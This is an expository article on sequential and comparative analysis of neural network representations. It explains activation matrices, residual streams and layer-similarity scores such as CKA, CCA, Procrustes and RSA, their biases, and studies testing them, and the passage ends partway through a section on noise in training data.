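# Sequential and comparative analysis of neural network representations

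## Two questions about a network's layers

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole network as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where the L functions are applied in order from f_1 to f_L. People choose the input and know how to interpret the output, but nobody assigns a meaning to the lists in between. Anyone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer, or what changed inside when an engineer enlarged or retrained it, has to study those lists directly.

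### The activation matrix

Each number in a layer's list is the activation of one unit (many papers say "neuron"). One input gives only one list, which is too little to analyze, so researchers run a fixed set of m inputs through the network and stack the lists from a layer of n units. The result is the activation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit and holds the layer's representation of those inputs.

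Suppose a layer has two units and the inputs are photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck. The rows of the activation matrix, one per photograph, might be (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.0, 1.2). The cat and the dog are 0.22 apart and the cat and the truck are 1.42 apart, so this layer places the two animals close together. The matrix can also be read by column, since each column holds one unit's responses to all three photographs. *SVCCA* (2017), which introduced one of the early methods for comparing layers, treats a unit's responses over the entire dataset as that unit's representation, and a layer as the space that its units' columns span.

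The output of a real layer has to be prepared to fit this format. In an image network, a layer typically produces a grid of positions with many channels at each. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list 28 × 28 positions and 256 channels for an early stage of one such network, ResNet-50, or 200,704 numbers per photograph. They averaged over positions, leaving one number per channel. A language model produces one list for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the analyst must decide what counts as a row. *LinguaMap* (2026) averages over all the tokens of a prompt, because a sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. Others keep only the last token. This choice matters, for reasons explained below.

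### Residual connections and the residual stream

Most current networks have a further ingredient that affects every comparison of layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had noticed that stacking more layers could make a network worse even on its own training data. On the ImageNet photographs their plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. This was odd, since the extra layers could in principle have copied their input unchanged and done no harm. Training evidently struggled to find that solution, so the group built it in. They let a small group of layers compute a correction F(x) and added the input back:

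y = F(x) + x

If a block should ideally return its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. With these residual connections, the 34-layer network reached an error of 25.03%, and the 18-layer one 27.88%. The "+ x" matters for the study of representations because each block's output includes its input as a term in the sum. He and colleagues also found that the learned corrections were generally small. Some resemblance between neighbouring layers therefore comes from the design, even before training.

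Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use this idea throughout. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding (a list of numbers looked up for that token). Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream also has no preferred axes. Leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the stream and every weight matrix that touches it to match without changing the model's behavior.

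### Within one network, across two

Sequential analysis examines how the representation changes from the input to the output of one network, and comparative analysis examines how the representations of two networks differ when both receive the same inputs. Most papers call these comparisons "within" and "across" models. For instance, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, sought a score for comparing representations "within and across neural networks" and proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), now the most widely used such score.

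In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) picture a network as a path on which each layer takes one step from the raw pixels towards the correct labels. They borrow their distance measures from Williams and colleagues (2021) and Shahbazi and colleagues (2021). They note that these earlier groups compared representations across models, while they compare representations within a single model to follow how information is transformed from input to output. The calculation is the same in both cases because, as Lange and colleagues note, the two activation matrices may come from two layers of one model or from two models, provided that the inputs are the same. The two analyses differ in their question and in what one may infer from the answer.

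Sequential analysis can measure each layer separately, without comparing layers with each other. *LinguaMap* passes an English prompt and its translation through one language model and computes, at every layer, how closely the two averaged vectors point in the same direction. This gives a curve over depth with one value per layer.

### One matrix, three blocks

When the analysis does compare layers, a single table called a layer similarity matrix can hold all the scores. Both edges list every layer of network A and network B, and each cell gives the similarity score for one pair of layers. The example below is for a network A with two layers and a network B with four. Its scores are invented, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

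| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| **A2** | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| **B1** | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| **B2** | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| **B3** | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| **B4** | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Sequential analysis uses the A–A block at the top left and the B–B block at the bottom right. Network A's representation changes substantially between its two layers, which have a similarity of 0.68. Network B's changes more overall, with a similarity of 0.48 between its first and last layers, but it changes gradually, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 between adjacent layers. Comparative analysis uses the A–B block at the top right. Layer A1 is most similar to B1 and B2, and A2 is most similar to B4, followed by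 B3, which suggests that the deeper network spreads the same work over more layers.

The A–A block always has a diagonal of ones, because every layer matches itself. The A–B block has no such diagonal and need not be square. For example, *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) maps nine points in a ResNet-20 onto 27 points in a ResNet-56, which makes 243 pairs. A trained comparison method predicts the entries in that block instead of computing a score for each pair. Some scores also depend on the direction of the comparison, and with these, B–A is not the mirror image of A–B. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses such a score to compare language models with vision models, and the two directions give different results across the whole grid of layer pairs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) merges five of the 13 representations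 in BERT base, a language model, into a single object and compares whole networks by one number instead of using a grid.

Two networks can show the same pattern in A–A and B–B and still represent their inputs differently. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that very wide or very deep image networks contain a long stretch of layers with nearly identical representations. This stretch appeared in every training run examined, so the sequential analyses of the networks looked alike. But the comparative analysis, which used the cross-network block, showed that the representations in those layers were unique to each model.

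### What a later layer can and cannot add

Inside one network, a known function leads from each layer to the next, and this puts a limit on what depth can do. If two photographs produce exactly the same activations at layer 5, they produce the same activations at layer 6, and no later layer can tell them apart again. Information theory has a general form of this, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

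I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A deterministic feed-forward layer therefore cannot add information about the input.

Later layers are nevertheless more useful for classification. Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each stage of ResNet-50 to name the object in a photograph, and the error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. They use the example of a lion in the savannah to explain how a later layer can be more useful without containing more information. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person spot the lion in time.

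A small example shows both effects. The inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally likely, and the property of interest is whether the number is large in size (−2 and 2) or small (−1 and 1). No single cut-off on the number line separates the two classes. If a layer computes the absolute value, the activations become 2, 1, 1 and 2, and a cut-off at 1.5 separates the classes. The layer also discards the sign, so the activation's information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a measure of the improvement that counts only the information a restricted family of predictors can use. It is defined as the fall in the best achievable prediction loss when the predictor is given the activation. For linear (logistic) predictors, usable information about the class rises in this example from 0 bits to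 1. The paper's own example is decryption, which makes a message readable without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

Language models may lose almost no information about their input as it passes through their layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a decoder-only transformer (the GPT type) different prompts lead to different final states at the last token, with probability one. The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, random initial weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. The result fails if someone deliberately gives two words the same embedding, and rounding the weights to a coarse grid can also make two prompts produce the same state. The guarantee does not extend to image networks with the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The group also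 ran billions of tests on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. The proof does not establish how easily a prompt can be recovered from its state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently. The algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues developed tests candidate words one position at a time, using the states at every token position.

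The limit applies to the full state of a layer, across all token positions. At the last position alone, information about the prompt can grow with depth, because the first embedding there represents only the last token and attention layers then copy in information from other positions. Activations inside a block may well hold less information than the block's output, because a residual connection carries the input around the block and adds it to the result.

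### Units without partners

Layer 5 of network A and layer 5 of network B share only their inputs, and neither layer is computed from the other. A late layer of B may therefore retain information that an early layer of A has discarded.

The units of separately trained networks don't correspond either. If we swap the two columns in the example with the cat, the dog and the truck, and swap the outgoing weights to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. The order of the units is arbitrary and depends on the random initialization. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) therefore began by aligning separately trained networks. It first paired each unit in one network with a single unit in the other, then allowed one-to-many and many-to-many matches. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) applied a strict criterion for a match and found almost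 no single units, or small sets of units, that represented the same thing in two networks. Networks often differ in their number of units, too. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives models of different widths the same sentences, computes a table of dissimilarities between the sentences for each model, and compares the tables. This works because each row represents the same input in every network, even when the columns don't match. In the example, the cat is still 0.22 from the dog and 1.42 from the truck after the swap.

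Units in different layers of a single plain network do not correspond to each other either. The residual stream is the exception, because each coordinate at one depth equals the same coordinate at an earlier depth plus whatever the layers in between have added. It therefore makes sense to subtract one layer's activations from another's within a residual stream, but not between two separately trained transformers, because either stream could be rotated freely.

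### Which question calls for which analysis

| Question | Analysis | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a property become readable? | Sequential | Each layer of A against the known property |
| Which layers are redundant? | Sequential | Runs of high scores in A–A, then a test that removes the layers |
| What does doubling the depth do? | Comparative, with sequential support | A–B for the matching of layers; A–A and B–B for the size of each step |
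| What did fine-tuning alter? | Comparative | A–B, with A the model before and B the model after |

Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new data, raises the borderline case of whether two checkpoints, copies of a network's weights saved at different moments of training, count as one network or two. Papers do not treat this case consistently. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, discuss changes across layers, changes across training time and differences between architectures under one heading, on comparing representations "across networks". The abstract of *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) lists comparing different networks and following representations over time as two open problems.

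Checkpoints fit better under comparative analysis. Their weights differ, and no layer of the earlier one feeds into a layer of the later one. The information limit therefore does not hold between them, and the later checkpoint can preserve a distinction that the earlier one lost. But unlike separately trained networks, checkpoints have units that correspond by origin, since unit 17 after fine-tuning is a modified version of unit 17 before it. Directly subtracting one activation matrix from the other is usually reasonable after a short training run, but after a long one it is unclear how much of each unit's old role survives.

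The fine-tuning question can be answered without the earlier checkpoint. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that switched from one training language to another. It tests for traces of the first language by using 500 recordings of it to compare these models with others trained on that language. Pairs of models that share a training language set the ceiling for the score, and models never trained on the first language set the floor. For some language pairs, the floor and ceiling were so close in the early layers that no pattern could be distinguished from noise.

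## How the similarity of two layers is measured

Sequential and comparative analysis both need a rule that turns two activation matrices into a single number. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen such rules. They can give very different numbers for the same pair of layers because they don't all ignore the same differences. These disagreements are easy to trace in two toy networks small enough to check by hand.

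### Two toy networks

Each network receives the same four inputs. Its first layer has two units, whose activations over the four inputs are a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The task is to predict the label c = (1, −1, −1, 1), which is 1 when a and b have the same sign and −1 when they differ. No weighted sum of a and b produces c, so the hidden layer has to compute it. To simplify the arithmetic, a, b and c each average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

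| | First layer | Hidden layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | a, b | a, b, c | c |
| **Network B** | a, b | a, 2c | c |

Network A keeps both original columns and adds the label at the same scale. Network B drops b and includes the label at twice the scale of a. As a result, every pair of inputs is equally far apart in A's hidden layer, at a squared distance of 8. In B's hidden layer, two inputs with the same label are at a squared distance of 4, and two with different labels are at 16 or 20.

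### Which differences a score ignores

A score is invariant to a change if applying that change to a layer leaves the score the same. Any usable score must be invariant to reordering the units, since their order is arbitrary. Most scores are also invariant to rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance between inputs, and to uniform scaling, which multiplies all activations by the same number. The broadest invariance in common use is to all invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and shrink others but cannot shrink any to zero.

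There is a good argument for a similarity score that ignores any invertible linear map. If such a map M changes a layer's activations from X to XM, the next layer can change its weights from W to M⁻¹W. The product is still XW, so the network's output is unchanged. However, Kornblith and colleagues point out that training depends on scale, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the activations vary most. Networks trained from different random initializations also develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance). Distances between inputs depend mainly on these components, so a score that ignores stretching loses that information.

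Suppose we apply an invertible linear map to B's hidden layer, changing it from [a, 2c] to [2a, c]. The nearest neighbour of input 1 changes from input 4, which has the same label, to input 2, which has the other label. Under a score that is invariant to all invertible linear maps, the two versions are identical, but the linear CKA between them is 0.47.

The wide invariance has a second cost, which Kornblith and colleagues proved as a theorem. Take two layers with n units each and m inputs, where n is at least m, and suppose both activation matrices, X and Y, have full rank m. Add rows to each until it is a square invertible matrix, and call the results X′ and Y′. The map M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XM = Y. For any third layer Z, an invariant score s must then satisfy

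s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z)

The score cannot distinguish X from Y, whatever they contain. Centering the columns (subtracting each unit's mean) removes one direction, so m − 1 units are enough to cause this problem with m inputs. For example, the three units in A's hidden layer span every centered direction that four inputs allow. Image networks easily have enough units. The early ResNet-50 stage has 200,704 activations per photograph, so an analyst would need more than 200,000 photographs to avoid the problem, unless they first averaged over positions. The theorem applies to layers from the same network or from different networks.

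### The formulas

Below, X and Y are activation matrices with the same m rows and centered columns, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to any invertible linear transformation of either layer. It first finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly over the inputs, with correlation ρ₁. Each later pair of sums must be uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on until no independent directions remain in the narrower layer. In practice, the ρs are computed as the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, where Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the columns of X and Y. The score is the mean of the ρs or of their squares.

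Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of minor directions. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components of each layer, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components and takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations ρᵢ, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum of |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| over the units j, where hᵢ holds the values of X's i-th canonical direction over the inputs and xⱼ is the column of X for unit j.

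Linear CKA compares how the two layers arrange the inputs. One first computes the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer, which gives two m × m tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of agreement. This sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y, so one can skip the large tables. A normalization brings the result between 0 and 1:

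CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

For the two hidden layers of the toy networks, the only nonzero dot products are a·a = 4 and c·2c = 8, so the numerator is 16 + 64 = 80. The norms in the denominator are √(4² + 4² + 4²) = 6.93 and √(4² + 16²) = 16.49, so the score is 80/(6.93 × 16.49) = 0.70. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, usually a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. A small σ gives more weight to close neighbours.

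The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one layer onto the other as closely as possible:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. Layers of different widths can be compared by adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. Dividing each matrix by its norm beforehand makes the squared distance run from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

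Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds a table for each layer of the dissimilarities between inputs, then correlates the two tables. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, and describes RSA as invariant to rotation. That is true for Euclidean distances but not strictly for correlation, which subtracts each input's mean activation over the units, because a rotation can change that mean. With squared Euclidean distances and suitable centering, RSA and linear CKA are equivalent. Without that centering, RSA is undefined for A's hidden layer, because the distances there are all equal and a correlation requires values that vary.

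Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. For each input i, one lists its k nearest neighbours in each layer, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/m) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If four of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both layers, that input contributes 0.4 to the average overlap. Unrelated layers score about k/(m − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and m is the number of inputs, so the score is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs. Rotating a layer's representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the overlap, but stretching it in some directions more than others can. For example, if one layer represents features a and c as [a, 2c] and the other as [2a, c], the overlap for k = 1 can be zero.

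Three of these scores give the following results for the toy networks. Procrustes values are squared distances after normalization, so low values mean similar layers.

| Pair of layers | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first and hidden** | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| **A: hidden and last** | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| **B: first and hidden** | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| **B: hidden and last** | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
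| **A hidden and B hidden** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

According to CKA and Procrustes, A changes more in its second step and B changes almost entirely in its first. CCA gives 1 for every pair that includes A's hidden layer, as the theorem implies, so it shows no change along A. It would also give 1 if B's hidden layer held any other two directions.

### Finding the same layer in another network

CKA became popular largely because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran in 2019. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changing only the random initialization. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often the two layers were at the same depth. They excluded the final class scores, which left nine layers to choose from, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

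| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel (three widths) | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA without normalization | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (mean ρ, mean ρ²) | 9.9%, 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (mean ρ, mean ρ²) | 1.4%, 10.6% |

Linear regression here predicts each unit of one layer from a weighted sum of the other layer's units, and the score is the share of variance explained. The row with 22.2% uses the same agreement between tables as linear CKA but without the normalization, so the difference between their scores shows how much the normalization contributes.

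Linear CKA's lead was specific to this kind of network. On transformers that translate English into German, every score did much better than chance, and linear CKA was often not the best. For activations taken after the residual addition, linear CKA correctly matched 73.6% of layers, CCA (mean ρ²) 95.2%, and the best Gaussian kernel 98.1%. These layers all had the same width, and the group used 75,804 tokens as inputs, so the width was far below the theorem's limit.

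The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should match. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) started from a similar intuition and compared two copies of the 12-layer BERT base that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, the two copies' seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, layer 7 was closer to the other copy's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. By Procrustes, this was true only in comparison with layers four or five steps away. PWCCA's weakness therefore appears when an analyst compares differences between networks with differences within one. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise to the small principal components, which the layers of a single network tend to pass on intact, and that CCA gives these components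 too much weight.

### Large components dominate CKA

CKA has the opposite problem. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component (up to a constant factor) and uᵢ the pattern of that component over the inputs, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

The mean squared CCA correlation uses the same double sum, but with every λ and μ set to 1 and the total divided by the width of the narrower layer. CKA instead weights each match between components in proportion to the product of their variances. If one shared component has ten times the scale of another in both layers, it has 100 times the variance in each layer and 10,000 times the weight. A single large first component can therefore determine almost the entire score. In the toy hidden layers, the label direction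 contributes 64 of the 80 units in the numerator, although B's label column has only twice the scale of its other column.

In B's last step, CKA between the hidden and last layers is 0.97, even though the last layer has lost column a completely. An analyst who relied on CKA would conclude that the step changed almost nothing.

Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier (a linear probe) on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all components, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then recorded how much they could delete before each similarity score showed a difference larger than the seed baseline, which is the distance between networks that differ only in their random initialization.

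| Score | Components deleted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA and Procrustes differ in how much weight they give to small principal components. When two layers have the same principal components at different scales, the Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the scales, so a moderate difference in a small component still affects it. CKA depends on products of the squared scales, so the largest components dominate it.

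Within a network, this failure can make a layer that discards information look redundant. One large component that persists through many layers can also make them all look alike, which matters when interpreting the long stretches of near-identical layers in very large image networks. Across networks, two models can get a high similarity score because they share a few large components, even if they differ in everything else.

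### Too few inputs for the number of units

The CKA formula above also overestimates similarity when there are few inputs. The diagonal entries of the tables K and L are each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive. In a wide layer of unrelated random activations, these entries are much larger than the others, so two such tables look alike even when the layers have nothing in common. For independent Gaussian activations, the formula gives an expected score of roughly n/(m + n), with n units in each layer and m inputs. With 4,096 units, this is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. The units of a trained layer are correlated, so they behave like fewer independent units, but CKA still overestimates similarity.

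A's hidden layer places the four inputs at equal distances. A very wide layer of pure noise would do the same, so it would also get a CKA score of 0.82 with A's first layer and 0.58 with its last.

Noise can raise or lower the CKA score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a test where adding random noise to token-averaged activations, or shuffling the inputs, raised the ordinary CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) contains a derivation in which noise in many irrelevant units lowers CKA between otherwise identical layers. These results are compatible because, as noise takes over one layer, its table approaches the identity and CKA moves towards a limiting value of at most about √(k/m), where k is the number of dimensions that the other layer occupies. The score therefore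 falls if it started above the limiting value and rises if it started below.

The standard remedy sets the diagonals of K and L to zero. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the results and **1** for a column of ones, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((m−1)(m−2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (m−2)] / (m(m−3))

and divides by √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this debiased CKA, which runs from −1 to 1 and stays near 0 for unrelated layers. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) includes a check with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units. After deliberately mismatching the inputs, debiased CKA was at most 0.00054. For A's hidden layer the debiased score is zero divided by zero, which is reasonable for a layer in which no two inputs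 are closer than any others.

The analyst can also use shuffling to correct the score, by recomputing it many times with the rows of one matrix in random order and comparing the real score with those results. In a simulation with 1,024 inputs and layers of increasing width, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that CKA calibrated this way closely matched debiased CKA. The method also works for scores that have no debiasing formula.

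A "debiased" score can still be biased, because neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They also identify a second bias, which arises when the recorded units are themselves a sample, as in brain recordings. Comparing a unit with itself then inflates each layer's similarity to itself but not the similarity between the two layers. Because CKA divides by these self-similarities, this bias lowers the score, whereas having few inputs raises it. An analyst who has every unit of an artificial layer can treat the units as fixed and needs only the correction for inputs.

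Their alternative skips the normalization and measures the distance between the two centered tables, after dividing each by its layer's number of units. The square of this distance, D², does have an unbiased estimator. Its variance is at most a constant times D²ε + ε², where

ε = 1/m + 1/n_X + 1/n_Y

and n_X and n_Y are the numbers of sampled units. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so photographs do not need exponentially more samples than simple stimuli. The smallest of the three samples matters most. With 10,000 inputs and 50 units from each system, ε is 0.0401, and a million inputs would only lower it to 0.0400.

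Using too few inputs biases both sequential and comparative analysis. In an image network whose layers differ in width, this bias can create a false trend over depth. Across networks of different sizes, it can make the larger ones look more alike. A later section takes this into account when discussing whether networks converge as they grow.

### Which inputs the analyst chooses

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that the error in a similarity score shrinks as a uniform sample of inputs or units grows, but a skewed sample converges to a different score. Measuring the same inputs repeatedly reduces noise but does not correct the skew.

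Scores that depend on close neighbours need more inputs to be stable than scores that depend on the overall arrangement. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, but CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

Sometimes very few inputs determine the result. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that Davari and colleagues (2022, 2023) showed that shifting a layer's activations for a subset of inputs can change CKA almost at will without changing the network's behavior. For example, suppose a layer has a single unit with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) on four inputs, and the next layer's output depends only on whether the activation is positive. Adding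 10 to the first activation gives (11, 1, −1, −1), which leaves the next layer's output unchanged, but CKA between the original and altered layers is 0.49.

The same shift can also make unrelated layers look similar. Columns a and b are uncorrelated and have a CKA of 0. Adding 10 to the first input's value in both raises CKA to 0.92, because both layers now mainly separate that input from the other three. Debiasing doesn't fix this when such outliers make up a fixed share of the data, because the score is then sensitive to them even with unlimited inputs.

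An outlier input that persists from layer to layer makes a network look as if it barely changes, and one that two networks share makes them look alike. A simple check is to recompute the similarity score without the inputs that have the largest activations. Outliers affect neighbour overlap less, because moving one input far away removes at most one entry from any other input's list of nearest neighbours.

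### Testing the scores against what networks do

Every similarity score has some weakness, so researchers began to test the scores against differences they could establish independently. Ding and colleagues collected sets of networks and layers, measured how each performed on some task, and checked whether larger distances between representations went with larger differences in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for language models. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

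| What varied, and the performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth; probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components; probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed; accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Procrustes always performed nearly as well as the best score, which is the main argument for using it. The third row also suggests that a good score should not always ignore the random seed. Networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on these sentences, and PWCCA, the score most sensitive to seeds, tracked the differences best. No score was very useful in the last row.

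In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 scores and six tests on graph, language and image networks. Five of the tests compare models. Two of these check whether a score follows differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other three check whether it separates models trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, models that rely on a planted shortcut from those that don't, and models trained with different amounts of data augmentation. The sixth test compares layers within one network and checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. The table shows correlations from two of the tests. Jaccard similarity, a close relative of neighbour overlap, divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one.

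| Score | Layer order, BERT | Layer order, ResNet18 | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 0.11 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Jaccard | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but when it is used to compare different networks, its scores correlate with the similarity of their predictions in the wrong direction. A measure that works within a network may therefore not work between networks. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks, while Jaccard similarity ranked first for image models. The five cross-model tests use only the last hidden layer, so they don't directly show how well the measures compare intermediate layers.

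Wu and colleagues instead tested whether a similarity score groups 35 image models by architecture and training method. They subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divided the result by the typical spread of the scores. RSA reached 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, while more flexible mappings such as linear regression separated the families less well. This test favors scores that are sensitive to architecture, but someone looking for what different architectures have in common might want a score that is less sensitive to it.

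### Differences in how the units are organized

Scores that ignore rotation all miss some differences between networks. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a second training goal that pushed units to specialize in single digits. Over 20 seeds, average CKA was 0.976 with and without the extra goal, and RSA and Procrustes did not change significantly either. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Yet the specialized networks classified slightly fewer blurred images correctly (28.2% against 31.8%), and their units formed more class-specific pathways. A rotation can mix specialized units into unspecialized ones without moving any input relative to another, so a score that ignores rotation cannot detect this difference. This limitation matters mainly for claims that two networks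 work in the same way.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, raise a related problem with straight-line distances. CKA and Procrustes treat a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up as dissimilar, even though distances along their surfaces are identical. The paper's method compares how each network locally stretches the surface on which the inputs lie.

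### Noise in the training data

Even an accurate score can be low for a reason unrelated to architecture. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent noisy datasets and measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts closeness in the other. For a two-layer linear network they derived the correlation ρ between the learned representations. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S of the training data and on α, the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

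ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

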